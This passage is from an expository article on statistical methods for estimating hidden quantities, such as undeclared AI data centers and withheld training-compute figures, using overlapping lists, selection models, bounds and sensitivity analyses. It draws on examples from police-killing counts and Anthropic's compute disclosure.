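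More lists make the assumption weaker but also harder to judge. With four lists, the assumption is that certain ratios of odds ratios are equal. Serge Aleshin-Guendel, Mauricio Sadinle and Jon Wakefield, in *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation*, doubt that analysts can tell whether this is plausible in practice. They say that with more than three lists, it is hard even to know in which direction the assumption is likely to fail.

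### Choosing which pairs are dependent

Analysts often drop some of the pairwise terms as well, because a model with fewer terms gives more precise estimates. If they assume that satellite finds and company statements are independent among sites without permits, for instance, the unseen count is 11 × 10 ÷ 5 = 22. The choice of terms changes the answer:

| Pairs allowed to be dependent | Unseen sites | Total |
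|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 102 |
| Any one pair | 17 | 103 |
| Permits with satellites, satellites with companies | 20 | 106 |
| Permits with companies, satellites with companies | 20 | 106 |
| Permits with satellites, permits with companies | 22 | 108 |
| All three pairs | 37 | 123 |
| True number | 54 | 140 |

Standard statistical tests would lead an analyst to choose the worst of these estimates. The model with no dependence fits the seven counts well, predicting 13.6 sites where there are 12 and 22.9 where there are 24. Chance alone would produce a worse fit about 73 percent of the time. This model also scores best on the two most common measures for choosing a model, the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria, which reward a good fit and penalize extra terms. Yet its 95 percent interval, 94 to 120 sites, excludes the true number. The interval for the model with all three pairs includes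 the true number but is much wider, from 93 to 280.

Fienberg recommended the model with the fewest terms that fits the data, though he warned that too few would bias the estimate. Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues recommend keeping every term except the highest-order one, because dropping a term adds an assumption that has to be right. The example supports their advice, but an interval of 93 to 280 is too wide to be much use to a regulator.

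Real data can be even more sensitive to this choice. Sun and colleagues had three lists that together named 306 people who inject drugs in Brussels. The three-list models gave totals from 370 to 880, and the model with the best Bayesian score gave 688. In simulations based on these data, the 95 percent intervals from models chosen by that score contained the true number at most about 80 percent of the time.

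Small changes to the selection rule can also change the estimate. Binette and Steorts took a British study of modern slavery and varied the statistical threshold for including pairwise terms. A threshold of 0.02 gave an interval of 10,000 to 15,000 people, and a very slightly stricter one gave 10,000 to 30,000.

### Small overlaps

The estimate of 123 depends heavily on the five sites that are on the satellite and company lists but not the permit list. If there were four, the estimated number of unseen sites would rise from 37 to 47, and if there were six, it would fall to 31. If there were none, the formula would divide by zero.

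Adding lists makes this worse. Five lists would spread the 86 known sites over 31 cells, fewer than three per cell on average, and many cells would be empty. Every new list also has to be matched with all the others, so five lists require ten comparisons. *Multiple sample estimation of population and census undercount* deals with imperfect matching by modeling the matching errors, and tests the model on a rehearsal for the 1990 US census.

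When lists rarely overlap, different methods can give similar estimates even if those estimates are wrong. In the five datasets that Binette and Steorts examined, only 5 to 17 percent of the people were on more than one list. In the two datasets with the fewest overlaps, all the methods gave results close to those of a model that assumes the lists are independent, because there was too little overlap to measure any dependence.

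### Lists that copy one another

A third list is of little use if its compilers copied it from the other two. Suppose the company list were a database built from permits and satellite finds. Every site on it would also be on at least one of the other lists, so n₀₀₁ would be zero, and the formula would give zero unseen sites.

Lists of data centers may well include entries copied from one another. Epoch AI used its older database of GPU clusters to find leads for its newer inventory, so an analyst should probably merge the two. For other lists, the analyst could trace where each entry came from and remove the copied ones. Pairwise terms can also correct for some copying, but not fully for a source that influences all three lists, such as a widely read news article that leads to a permit search, a satellite check and a company statement.

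The direction of copying matters too. If researchers look at satellite images only of places mentioned in the news, every satellite find will also be on the news list. A log-linear model treats dependence as mutual and has no natural way to express this. *A Continuous-Time Markov Chain Framework for Population Size Estimation from Multi-List Data* (Schaller, Titman and McCrea, 2026) models listing as a process over time, in which being on one list can change the rate at which another list picks up the same unit. The model can include a list that only records units already on another list, or one that prevents any later record, as a death register does. In the paper's simulations, ignoring a list of the second kind biased the estimates. The method is slow with many lists, and the analyst has to know the order in which the lists work, because the final counts don't contain dates.

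### Chao's lower bound

An analyst who doesn't trust any of these models can look for a minimum instead. The statistician Anne Chao developed a widely used lower bound in the 1980s. If f₁ is the number of sites on exactly one list and f₂ the number on exactly two, then for k lists

unseen ≥ ((k − 1) ÷ k) × f₁² ÷ (2 × f₂)

In the example, 45 sites appear on only one of the three lists and 30 appear on two, so the bound is (2/3) × 45² ÷ 60 = 22.5 unseen sites, for a total of at least 108.5. The bound is correct but well below 140.

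The bound allows sites to differ in any way, but it assumes that a given site is equally likely to appear on each list and that the lists don't influence each other. If companies avoided naming sites that had already appeared in permit records, more sites would appear only once and the estimated minimum could be too high. Chance errors can also push it above the true number.

### Hidden groups and averages of models

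A latent-class model assumes that the population contains several hidden groups and that the lists are independent within each group. The invented country fits this assumption exactly, with large sites as one group and small sites as the other. But Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues prove that, under this model, the lists can determine the total only if there are at least twice as many lists as groups, so two groups need four lists rather than three.

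Some analysts use Bayesian versions with many more groups. The program that Binette and Steorts tested allows up to ten groups by default, and ten groups would need 20 lists under that rule. With fewer lists, the result depends partly on the analyst's prior assumptions about the groups, even after collecting more data of the same kind.

Bayesian model averaging fits many models, each with its own pairwise terms for dependence between lists, instead of choosing one. It weights their estimates by how well the models fit and how plausible they seemed beforehand, so the final interval includes uncertainty about which pairs of lists are dependent. But in the usual version every model assumes no highest-order interaction, so averaging them does not protect against that assumption being wrong.

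### Using what is known about each site

If size causes most of the dependence, an analyst who knows each site's size can correct for it directly. Manjari Das, Edward Kennedy and Nicholas Jewell, in *Doubly robust capture-recapture methods for estimating population size*, assume that one known pair of lists is independent among units with the same characteristics. The chance that a site with characteristics x is on at least one list is then

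γ(x) = q₁₂(x) ÷ (q₁(x) × q₂(x))

Here, among listed sites of that kind, q₁ is the share on the first chosen list, q₂ is the share on the second, and q₁₂ is the share on both.

In the example, γ is 0.933 for large sites and 0.375 for small ones. Dividing the 56 large and 30 small sites on the three lists by these values gives the correct total of 140. Applying the two-list formula to each group gives the same total. The company list only makes the estimate more precise here, by adding ten sites to the data.

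With many characteristics, such as owner, country and opening date, simple counting no longer works and the analyst has to predict the shares with regression or machine learning. The predictions will contain errors, but a doubly robust estimator combines them so that the errors mostly multiply instead of adding up. Two errors of 10 percent, for example, leave an error of about 1 percent. One badly predicted share does little harm if the shares it is multiplied with are accurate.

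Despite this robustness, the method still relies on the independence assumption. If some owners avoid both permits and satellite detection, and nothing in the data distinguishes them from other owners, the estimate will be too low however good the predictions are. *Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* addresses a separate problem by extending the method to listed sites with missing information.

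*Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity* (Dulce Rubio and Kennedy, 2024) combines characteristics with the log-linear model, and the resulting method needs a weaker assumption. In the example, permits and satellite finds would only have to be independent among sites of the same size that no company has named. The method also works better with sparse data, because an analyst with five lists who applies the log-linear model to three of them needs sites in seven cells rather than 31.

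### Different totals from the same data

All these methods require an assumption about how the unseen sites resemble the listed ones, and the estimate can depend heavily on it. The statistician William Link showed in *Nonidentifiability of population size from capture-recapture data with heterogeneous detection probabilities* (2003) that reasonable models can predict essentially the same observations from populations of very different sizes.

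Link (2004), in *Individual heterogeneity and identifiability in capture–recapture models*, gives a numerical example. Researchers try to catch animals on five occasions, and some animals are easier to catch than others. One model assumes that the chance of capture follows a beta distribution, and another that it follows a logit-normal distribution. Both are standard choices. For every 100 animals caught at least once, the models predict:

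| | Logit-normal model | Beta model |
|---|---|---|
| Caught once | 38.1 | 38.1 |
| Caught twice | 23.1 | 23.1 |
| Caught three times | 16.5 | 16.6 |
| Caught four times | 12.8 | 12.7 |
| Caught five times | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Never caught | 83 | 156 |

It would take an enormous sample to tell these models apart, yet one implies a population of 183 and the other 256.

The difficulty remains even without animals that are almost impossible to catch. In another of Link's examples, every animal has at least a 5 percent chance of being caught at some point in six attempts. Two different distributions then predict exactly the same data, so no sample size could distinguish them, but one implies 22 uncaught animals for every 100 caught and the other 15.

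If p is an animal's chance of capture on each occasion, the chance of catching it exactly j times in T attempts is proportional to p^j × (1 − p)^(T − j). Multiplying this out gives powers of p no higher than T, so the data depend only on the averages of p, p², and so on up to p^T. If all of these averages are 10 percent higher in one population than in another, 10 percent more animals will be caught once, 10 percent more twice, and so on. The proportions among the caught animals will be identical, and only the uncaught share will differ. With three lists, only three averages have to match, so it is even easier to find populations that produce indistinguishable data.

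*On Identifiability in Capture–Recapture Models* (Holzmann, Munk and Zucchini, 2006) challenged this result, giving conditions under which the data determine the population size if the analyst knows which family of distributions is correct. Link replied that the problem occurs between families, according to *On the Nonidentifiability of Population Sizes* (Mao, 2008). An analyst who can't rule out the logit-normal model therefore gains little from knowing the beta model's answer.

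Farcomeni and Tardella (2009), in *Identifiability of Population Size from Capture-Recapture Data with Heterogeneous Detection Probabilities*, argued that the difficulty disappears if the analysis also uses the probability of the total number caught. But that total is a single number that depends on both the population size and the chance of being caught, and Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues point out that one number can't provide reliable estimates of both. Farcomeni and Tardella (2012), in *Identifiability and inferential issues in capture-recapture experiments with heterogeneous detection probabilities*, later showed that estimates of the undetected share made this way converge to a lower bound. Their approach therefore supports reporting a minimum but doesn't recover the true total.

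Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues extend the objection to every method based on overlapping lists. An analyst can test how well a model describes the listed units, but applying the model to the unlisted ones always requires an identifying assumption that the data can't test. Fienberg acknowledged this about his own model in 1972, writing, "We have no way of checking this assumption." The choice of assumption can change the estimate substantially. For deaths in the Kosovo war, assuming that two of four lists were independent gave an estimate of 9,691, while assuming no highest-order interaction gave 16,941.

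If nobody can justify an identifying assumption for a particular dataset, they conclude, nobody should publish an estimate from it.

### Ranges instead of single estimates

Analysts who know something about the lists can use that knowledge to set a range for the unseen count. In the three-list example, let r be the odds ratio between permits and satellite finds among unnamed sites, divided by the same odds ratio among named sites. The unseen count is then 37.2 × r, where analysts usually assume r = 1.

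An analyst who knows that companies mostly name large sites would expect r to be above 1, for the reason given earlier. If r is between 1 and 2, the total is between 123 and 160. The true value of r is 1.45, so the correct total of 140 falls within this range. But choosing that range for r required knowledge of which sites companies name. An analyst who expected r to be between 0.7 and 1 would have reported a total of 112 to 123, which is too low.

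Chance errors widen these ranges greatly. In the Brussels study, Sun and colleagues let the equivalent of r vary by only about 10 percent in either direction. One of their methods gave an interval of 493 to 2,057 people, and the other gave no finite upper limit.

Limits on the odds ratio between each pair of lists are easier to discuss because people who know how the lists were made may have a view on them. If every pair in the invented example has an odds ratio between 1 and 3, the total is between 100 and 147 before allowing for chance. Permits and satellite images alone gave a range of 100 to 148, so adding the company list barely narrows it.

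But a third list can show that the limits are wrong. Sun and colleagues thought all three pairs of Brussels lists were positively dependent, partly because treatment centers or needle exchanges had chosen the first participants in the fieldwork sample. If so, their counts imply at least 553 people, and at that total the odds ratio between the fieldwork and shelter lists is 5.1. An upper limit of 3 for every pair therefore conflicts with the data. With a limit of 10, the range is 553 to 889 before allowing for chance, and their 95 percent interval, which allows for it, is 454 to 1,284.

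For AI data centers, a range like this would at least show a regulator which assumption to question. Someone who thought the estimate was too low could argue for a higher odds ratio between permits and satellite finds, based on how the researchers searched.

### Sites that no list could include

Even a wide range leaves out sites that had no chance of being listed. Link notes that if some animals can't be caught, an analyst can at best estimate how many of the rest there are. Researchers usually dismiss this by saying they only want to estimate the observable part of the population.

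That answer may be acceptable for fish, but not for a regulator looking for undeclared AI compute. Suppose the invented country has ten more sites, run by an operator who uses ordinary warehouses, needs no permits and makes no public statements. All seven counts in the table would stay the same, and so would every estimate and interval based on them. Limits on the odds ratios would help only if the analyst had allowed for such an operator when choosing them.

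More lists help only if hidden sites have some chance of appearing on them. A fourth list drawn from news reports probably wouldn't include these sites, but electricity records or tips from employees might. Chip sales data would include the chips bought by operators of hidden sites, but can't show how many of these sites there are.

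## Correcting for figures that are withheld because of their size

Comparing lists helps an analyst count data centers that nobody has recorded. The names of the best-known AI models are public, and only their compute figures are missing. The analyst has to estimate each missing figure, but the developer may have withheld it because of its size, which would make the data missing not at random.

Any estimate of total compute requires an assumption about the models whose figures are withheld. An analyst who adds up only the published figures treats the other models as having used no compute. One who scales the published figures up to the full number of models assumes that the undisclosed models are the same size on average. Modelling how disclosure varies with size makes the assumption explicit, so other people can dispute and change it. It also uses evidence that the simpler methods ignore,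 because if disclosure becomes rarer as models get larger, a missing figure is some evidence that the model is large.

### Selection models

The best-known method comes from labor economics. Researchers who study women's wages can observe them only for women who have jobs, and a woman who could earn very little is less likely to take one. Heckman (1979), in *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error*, dealt with this kind of problem by using one equation for the quantity of interest and another for whether anyone observes it. For AI models, these would be

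log compute: y = xβ + u

disclosure: R = 1 if zγ + v > 0, otherwise R = 0

Here y is the exponent of a model's training compute (25 for 10^25 FLOP), x is what outsiders know about the model that bears on its compute, and z is what they know that bears on disclosure. The analyst estimates the weights β and γ, while u and v stand for everything else that affects compute and disclosure, respectively. If developers withhold compute figures for unusually large runs, models with a high u tend to have a low v, so the correlation ρ between u and v is negative.

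The usual version assumes that u and v follow a joint normal distribution. The average among disclosed models is then

average disclosed y = xβ + ρσλ, where λ = φ(zγ) ÷ Φ(zγ)

with σ as the standard deviation of u, φ as the height of the standard bell curve, and Φ(zγ) as the chance that a model with those characteristics has a public figure. An ordinary regression on the disclosed models leaves out the last term, and this omission is the "specification error" in Heckman's title. The correction takes two steps. The analyst uses all the models, including the silent ones, to estimate each one's chance of disclosure, then adds the resulting λ to the regression as one more variable.

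If developers disclose compute for half of all models, λ is about 0.8. With a σ of 0.5 and a ρ of −0.6, the disclosed models average 0.24 below the true mean exponent and the undisclosed ones 0.24 above it. A typical undisclosed model would then have used three times as much compute as a typical disclosed one.

The method works well only if z includes a variable that affects disclosure but not compute. If x and z contain the same variables, the regression can hardly separate the effect of λ from the effect of x, because λ is nearly linear in zγ over the range where the disclosure rate rises from 20 to 80 percent and λ falls from 1.40 to 0.35. The little separation that remains comes from a slight curve in λ, and it depends on the assumed normal distribution being right.

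Suppose that some developers present their models at a conference that asks authors to state their compute, that others present at one that doesn't, and that both groups' models have the same average size. In the first group, 80 percent disclose, with an average exponent of 25.40. In the second, 20 percent disclose, with an average of 25.08. The second average is 0.32 lower, and this gap must come from selection because the true averages are equal. Dividing −0.32 by 1.05, the difference in λ, gives a ρσ of about −0.3. The first group's λ is 0.35, so the true average is 25.40 + 0.3 × 0.35, or about 25.5.

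It is hard to find a variable that affects whether developers disclose their compute but doesn't affect how much they use. MiniMax and Z.ai had to reveal their compute spending when they sold shares in Hong Kong, but selling shares also raises money for larger training runs. A regulator could create a suitable variable by asking a random half of developers for their figures. If it could compel them to answer, it would have a random sample and wouldn't need the correction.

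The correction is especially unreliable for the leading developers because they disclose almost nothing. At a disclosure rate of 1 percent, λ is about 2.7, so an error of 0.2 in ρσ changes the estimated average by more than half an order of magnitude. For a company that never discloses, the analyst can only extrapolate from other companies.

### Pattern-mixture models

A selection model starts with the sizes of all models and then describes which sizes developers disclose. A pattern-mixture model starts with the two groups, disclosed and silent, and describes the sizes in each. Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues (2008), in *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart*, trace this second approach to Roderick Little's work in 1993. The two are different ways of splitting up the same joint distribution:

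selection: f(y, r | x) = f(y | x) × f(r | x, y)

pattern-mixture: f(y, r | x) = f(r | x) × f(y | x, r)

The second form makes it easier to see what the analyst doesn't know. The data give the disclosure rate, f(r | x), and the size distribution of disclosed models, f(y | x, r = 1), but not that of models whose sizes are withheld, f(y | x, r = 0). The analyst has to assume this last distribution. The simplest assumption is that it is the distribution for disclosed models shifted by a fixed amount, δ.

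A selection model involves an equivalent choice, but it is harder to see because it is made through ρ and the shape of the bell curve. Someone who knows AI hardware may have a view on whether undisclosed runs are three times as large as disclosed ones, but is unlikely to have one on ρ, the correlation between two error terms.

### Shadow variables

Under certain conditions, an analyst can estimate the compute of models whose figures are withheld instead of guessing at it. This requires a shadow variable, which outsiders can observe for every model, is correlated with compute, and is unrelated to disclosure among models with the same true compute. A selection model instead uses an extra variable that affects disclosure but is unrelated to compute.

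Suppose there are 100 models. The small ones took 10^25 FLOP each and the large ones 10^26. Outsiders know which models come from developers with access to a very large data center:

| | Very large data center | None | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosed, large model | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Disclosed, small model | 6 | 24 | 30 |
| Silent, size unknown | 30 | 32 | 62 |

Let a be the number of silent large models for each disclosed large one, and b the same ratio for small models. If access to a data center has no further connection with disclosure, a and b are the same in both columns:

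6a + 6b = 30

2a + 24b = 32

The solution is a = 4 and b = 1, so 32 of the models with withheld figures are large and 30 are small, which brings the total number of large models to 40. Assuming that the figures were missing at random would have given an estimate of only 25 from the same table, because large models make up half of the disclosed models in the first column and only 2 of the 26 in the second.

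Benchmark scores may well fail the conditions for a real shadow variable, though they are an obvious candidate. A developer with unusually efficient methods gets a high score for the compute it uses, and has more reason to keep that compute secret so competitors can't work out how efficient it is. Two models of the same size would then have different chances of disclosure depending on their scores. The electric power of the training site seems safer, but outsiders seldom know which model a site trained. An impossible answer, such as a negative a or b, would show that the assumption was wrong, but a plausible answer doesn't confirm it.

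### Bounds without a model

The economist Charles Manski took a more cautious approach, which is to assume nothing about why values are missing and work out every answer the data allow. If a share p of models disclose, then

average = p × disclosed average + (1 − p) × silent average

and the analyst replaces the silent average with the lowest and then the highest value it could have. Suppose that five of ten models disclose 10^25 FLOP each, and that the other five could be anywhere between 10^24 and 10^27. The average exponent is then between 24.5 and 26. The total is between 5.5 × 10^25 and 5.05 × 10^27, and the upper end is 92 times the lower.

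An analyst can use a company's chip count to set an upper limit on the compute for a single training run. With 1.7 million H100e at 40 percent utilization, OpenAI could have performed about 5 × 10^27 FLOP of 16-bit arithmetic in 90 days if it had used every chip for one run. This limit is far above any likely training run, but if the chip count is right, it holds regardless of why the company withheld the figure. The analyst can then add assumptions one at a time and see how much each narrows the range. Assuming that models with undisclosed compute are at least as large as those with disclosed compute, for instance, raises the minimum total in the example to 10^26.

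Molenberghs and colleagues compare bounds and models on a survey taken a month before Slovenia's vote on independence. Pollsters asked people whether they favored independence and whether they would vote. Not voting would count as a no. Many people answered "don't know" to one or both questions. Treating all these missing answers as no puts support at 69.4 percent, and treating them all as yes puts it at 90.4 percent. The actual result was 88.5 percent.

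Nine models with different assumptions about who answers "don't know" gave estimates between 74.1 and 89.2 percent. The missing-at-random estimate was 89.2 percent, or 88.3 percent when it also used a third survey question. An earlier analysis that let missingness depend on the missing answer gave 78.2 percent, much further from the actual result. Dropping everyone with a missing answer gave 92.8 percent, which is above the upper bound because it also discards people who answered no to one question and "don't know" to the other.

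Molenberghs and colleagues take the result as support for assuming, in the main analysis, that data are missing at random. Applying that assumption to AI compute would be reckless, because a company that has chosen what to publish has much more reason to hide an answer than an undecided voter does.

 No official count of training compute is due four weeks later, either.

### Why the data can't settle the question

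Molenberghs and colleagues' main theorem is that every model in which values are missing not at random has a missing-at-random counterpart that fits the observed data exactly as well.

The proof shows how to build the counterpart. The analyst fits the first model, rewrites it in pattern-mixture form, and replaces its distribution for the missing values with the one that missing at random implies. For compute figures, this means giving AI models with undisclosed compute the same distribution as disclosed models with the same characteristics. The disclosure rates and the disclosed sizes do not change. Only the distribution for the undisclosed figures changes, and there are no data to check it against.

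No statistical test on the dataset alone can therefore show that developers withhold large figures. A selection model might produce a strongly negative ρ, but this is evidence of selection only if u and v are normal. If there are fewer large disclosed models than a normal distribution would predict, the method attributes the shortage to withholding, but the true distribution might be skewed, with no selective withholding. For the same reason, a missing-at-random model that fits the data perfectly is not evidence that withholding is unrelated to size.

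As with Link's uncaught animals, better evidence has to come from outside the dataset, such as a leak, a later disclosure or an inspection.

### A sensitivity analysis

Without such evidence, an analyst can still show how much the answer depends on the assumption. Take the ten models again, five of which disclose 10^25 FLOP each, and suppose that the silent five are δ orders of magnitude larger:

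total = 5 × 10^25 × (1 + 10^δ)

| δ | Each silent model | Average exponent | Total | Silent models' share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 3.2 × 10^24 | 24.75 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 24% |
| 0 | 1.0 × 10^25 | 25.00 | 1.0 × 10^26 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 3.2 × 10^25 | 25.25 | 2.1 × 10^26 | 76% |
| 1 | 1.0 × 10^26 | 25.50 | 5.5 × 10^26 | 91% |

All four rows fit the five published figures equally well. From δ = 0 to δ = 1, the average exponent rises by 0.5, which is a factor of 3.2 in compute, while the total rises by a factor of 5.5. At δ = 2, the two factors relative to δ = 0 would be 10 and about 50.

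Totals are more sensitive because the largest models dominate them, whereas an average on a log scale gives every model the same weight. If one of ten models used 10^27 FLOP and the rest used 10^25, the average exponent would be 25.2, compared with 25 if all ten had used 10^25, but the total would be about 11 times as large.

Variation among the silent models has a similar effect. Suppose that δ is 0.5 and that the exponents of the silent models follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5. The average exponent is still 25.25, but the expected total rises from 2.1 × 10^26 to about 3.6 × 10^26. An analyst therefore needs to estimate the spread of these exponents as well as their average.

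Log-scale averages can also distort trends when secrecy changes over time. If every developer disclosed in 2020 but half withheld their figures in 2026, with δ = 1, a trend based on disclosed models would end half an order of magnitude too low and understate annual growth by a factor of about 1.2.

### Outside estimates of silent models

The main evidence for choosing δ comes from outside estimates of individual models, which make up most of the points on the chart that Bachler and colleagues use. Estimates from parameters and data, or from hardware and time, use facts about the model itself, so the developer's reasons for withholding the compute figure don't matter if the inputs are right. Estimates from benchmark scores rely on a missing-at-random assumption, because they treat models with withheld figures as being as efficient as those with disclosed figures.

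The hardware calculation requires the number format as well as the chips, because a chip's peak speed depends on the format. When a paper doesn't give the format, Epoch AI often has to guess it. Guessing was fairly easy for models from before 2019, which typically used 32-bit numbers. For an H100, a wrong guess between 8-bit and 16-bit numbers makes the estimate wrong by a factor of two. When utilization is missing, Epoch AI uses values from comparable models of the same period.

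Some disclosures hardly narrow the estimate of training compute. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* mentions developers that report "months" of training or "trillions" of data points. If "months" means two to six and utilization is between 30 and 50 percent, the estimate for a known set of chips could vary fivefold. Epoch AI's "speculative" grade covers figures that rest on partial hardware details, benchmark scores or leaks.

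According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, the grades have referred to 90 percent intervals since June 2024. If the errors follow a bell curve on the log scale, these intervals imply that a model's expected compute is about 1.25 times its central estimate for a confident entry, 2.7 times for a likely one and 9 times for a speculative one. The last factor is probably too high, since limits on chip supply rule out the largest values, but adding up central estimates could still make the total much too low.

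Readers can't tell from a grade whether the errors all go the same way. If ten speculative estimates had independent errors, their average exponent would have a standard error of about 0.3, or a factor of two. But averaging would not remove an error that arose because all ten relied on the same outdated view of how efficiently developers train models.

### Anthropic's disclosure

In December 2026 Anthropic gave outsiders a rare chance to check their estimates of the compute used to train Claude. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released that year with less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that set new performance records. The statement comes from *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, a post by Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026). IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*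 (2026) reports that co-founder Sam McCandlish said outsiders had generally overestimated the compute behind Claude, and that some models used well under 10^26 FLOP.

*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, points out that the limit also covers post-training, the stages that follow a model's initial training on large amounts of text (pretraining). This makes the statement stronger, because many outside estimates count only pretraining. However, Anthropic didn't give a figure for any particular model or name the models that fall under the limit.

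In the same thread, Vladimir Nesov, who has published detailed estimates of model sizes, revised one of them. He had guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4 models initially took 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train. He now thinks that some of them were probably below 10^26, and he changed his inputs to fit:

| | Earlier guess | Revised guess |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Training tokens per active parameter | 120 | 60 |
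| Number format in training | 8-bit | 16-bit |
| Training hardware | 50,000 H100s | 25,000 H100s |
| Utilization | 0.6–0.7 | about 0.4 |

Under the rule of six operations per parameter per token, the earlier guess implies 78 trillion tokens and 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP, and the revised one implies 27 trillion tokens and 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP. Halving the tokens per parameter accounts for a factor of two. The smaller model accounts for another factor of two, because it needs fewer operations per token and is trained on fewer tokens.

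The hardware calculation gives nearly the same answer. Switching from 8-bit to 16-bit arithmetic halves the number of operations the same chips perform, and Nesov also halved the number of chips. Together these changes reduce 3 × 10^26 to 7.5 × 10^25.

Utilization affects the estimate because the cost of running the finished model for customers has to fit Anthropic's prices and likely profit margin. When chips achieve less of their peak speed, each answer costs more, so a smaller model can be consistent with the same price. Nesov calculated that a model half the size would need a utilization of about 0.3. He settled on 0.4 along with the other changes.

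These revised inputs are still guesses. Nesov adjusted several numbers to satisfy one upper limit, and other combinations satisfy it too. A model with 650 billion active parameters and 39 tokens per parameter would fall just under 10^26, as would one with 370 billion parameters and 120 tokens per parameter.

If the Opus 4 models were below the limit, Nesov's earlier guess was at least three times too high. That error is modest for this field and well within the factor of 10 that Epoch AI allows for a "likely" estimate. The disclosure is therefore better evidence that estimates for Claude were biased in one direction than that their stated ranges were too narrow.

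### How far the result applies to other companies

Anthropic's undisclosed training runs seem to have been unusually small for the models' abilities. An analyst who assumed that companies withhold figures because the figures are large would have corrected in the wrong direction. Relative to Nesov's earlier guess, δ for these models would be below −0.48, even though the models may well be larger than most with published figures.

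The same correction might not work for OpenAI or Google. McCandlish believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, though he acknowledges that he can't see their training data. If he is right, benchmark comparisons would overestimate Claude's compute but not theirs. Overestimates for different Claude models also aren't independent tests, because the models share methods and sometimes earlier training, and outsiders used similar assumptions for all of them.

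Some evidence suggests a wider problem with benchmark comparisons. Radar Digital reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss, a measure of error in predicting text, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining result than its o3 model but a lower score, 137 against 149. Much of the difference comes from reinforcement learning, which trains a model further by rewarding good answers. Reinforcement learning also takes compute, but an analyst can't assume that it raises scores at the same rate as pretraining.

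The relationship between compute and performance may also have changed recently. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that, across 13 OpenAI models, loss on the company's own code fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. If better methods explain much of the acceleration, a curve fitted to older models will overestimate the compute of OpenAI's new models too. But larger training runs would also reduce the loss, and we can't tell from these figures alone which explanation is right.

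Company spending is an even less reliable guide to a single run. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At an assumed price of $2 per H100-hour and 40 percent utilization, 10^26 FLOP would cost about $140 million, or 1.4 percent of that spending. An analyst who assigned a tenth of the quarter's spending to one model would estimate about 7 × 10^26 FLOP.

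The word "most" also limits what we can conclude about Anthropic's own total. Nesov thinks Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more than 10^26 FLOP. If four models used 7 × 10^25 FLOP each and a fifth used 3 × 10^26, the statement would be true, but the fifth model would account for just over half of the compute.

Anthropic also chose to publish this limit, so the check comes from a self-selected source. McCandlish said that publishing has a competitive downside but that the issue had become too important for continued secrecy. Other developers may have stayed silent because their figures are larger or smaller, or because they weigh that downside differently. A regulator could measure the bias in outside estimates much better with exact figures for even a few randomly chosen models than with one upper limit that a developer volunteered.

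## How list estimates have fared where reporters had reasons to hide

A company that wants to hide a data center will try to keep it off every list. The best evidence on whether overlapping lists still give useful estimates then comes from killings and forced labor. Police forces, armed groups and traffickers have reasons to keep their victims out of the records, and witnesses may be too frightened to report them. Researchers have used overlapping lists to estimate how many people US police killed, how many died in Peru's internal war and how many were in modern slavery in the United Kingdom. Nobody knows any of these true numbers, but in the United States and Peru someone later compiled a much better list.

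### Killings by police in the United States

In 2003 the Bureau of Justice Statistics (BJS), part of the US Justice Department, began trying to record every death during an arrest. A coordinator in each state collected the cases. The FBI had its own list of killings that police forces reported and considered justified. Banks, Couzens and colleagues (2015), in *Arrest-Related Deaths Program Assessment*, compared the two lists for homicides by police in 2003–2009 and 2011:

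| | On the FBI list | Not on the FBI list |
|---|---|---|
| On the BJS list | 1,681 | 1,939 |
| Not on the BJS list | 1,704 | 2,103 (estimated) |

The estimated total is 7,427 deaths. The BJS program recorded 49 percent of them and the FBI recorded 46 percent, while 28 percent were on neither list.

Matching was difficult because the two lists had no names or identity numbers in common. Banks and colleagues compared the police agency, sex and year, then the date, age and race. A computer repeated the matching 1,000 times, choosing randomly among the plausible pairs. The estimated coverage varied by less than two percentage points across the repetitions, but this doesn't rule out errors that affect every repetition, such as wrong agency codes.

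They treated 49 percent as a best case, partly because some police agencies were on neither list and might have had deaths too. To allow for this, they used the overlap between the lists to estimate how many such agencies there were, and assumed that these averaged as many homicides as the others. This lowered estimated coverage to 36 percent, which implies about 9,900 deaths. This estimate is probably too pessimistic. Agencies on both lists averaged 5.2 homicides and agencies on only one averaged 1.5, so the agencies on neither were probably small.

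Banks and colleagues accepted that they could not test whether the lists were independent. They expected that reporting a death to one program would sometimes encourage and sometimes discourage reporting it to the other, with little overall effect. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group, a nonprofit that applies statistics to violence, disagreed the same day. Its *BJS Report on Arrest-Related Deaths* pointed out that publicized deaths are more likely to be on both lists, and that the lists might share sources. In 26 states, BJS coordinators found homicides only through the news media.

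Lum and Ball (2015), in *Estimating Undocumented Homicides with Two Lists and List Dependence*, quantified this objection. They used homicide data from Colombia, Guatemala, Kosovo, Sierra Leone and Syria, where having at least three lists let them estimate the dependence between each pair. The share of pairs that were positively dependent ranged from 68 percent in Syria to 93 percent in Kosovo. When they applied these values to the American counts, they estimated a total of about 10,000 deaths, with 47 percent on neither list. This estimate corresponds to an odds ratio of about 2.4 between the BJS and FBI lists.

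The weak point is the assumption that American police records resemble lists from other countries, most of which were at war. Colombia may be the closest match, since one of its lists came from the national police and another from media and nongovernmental reports.

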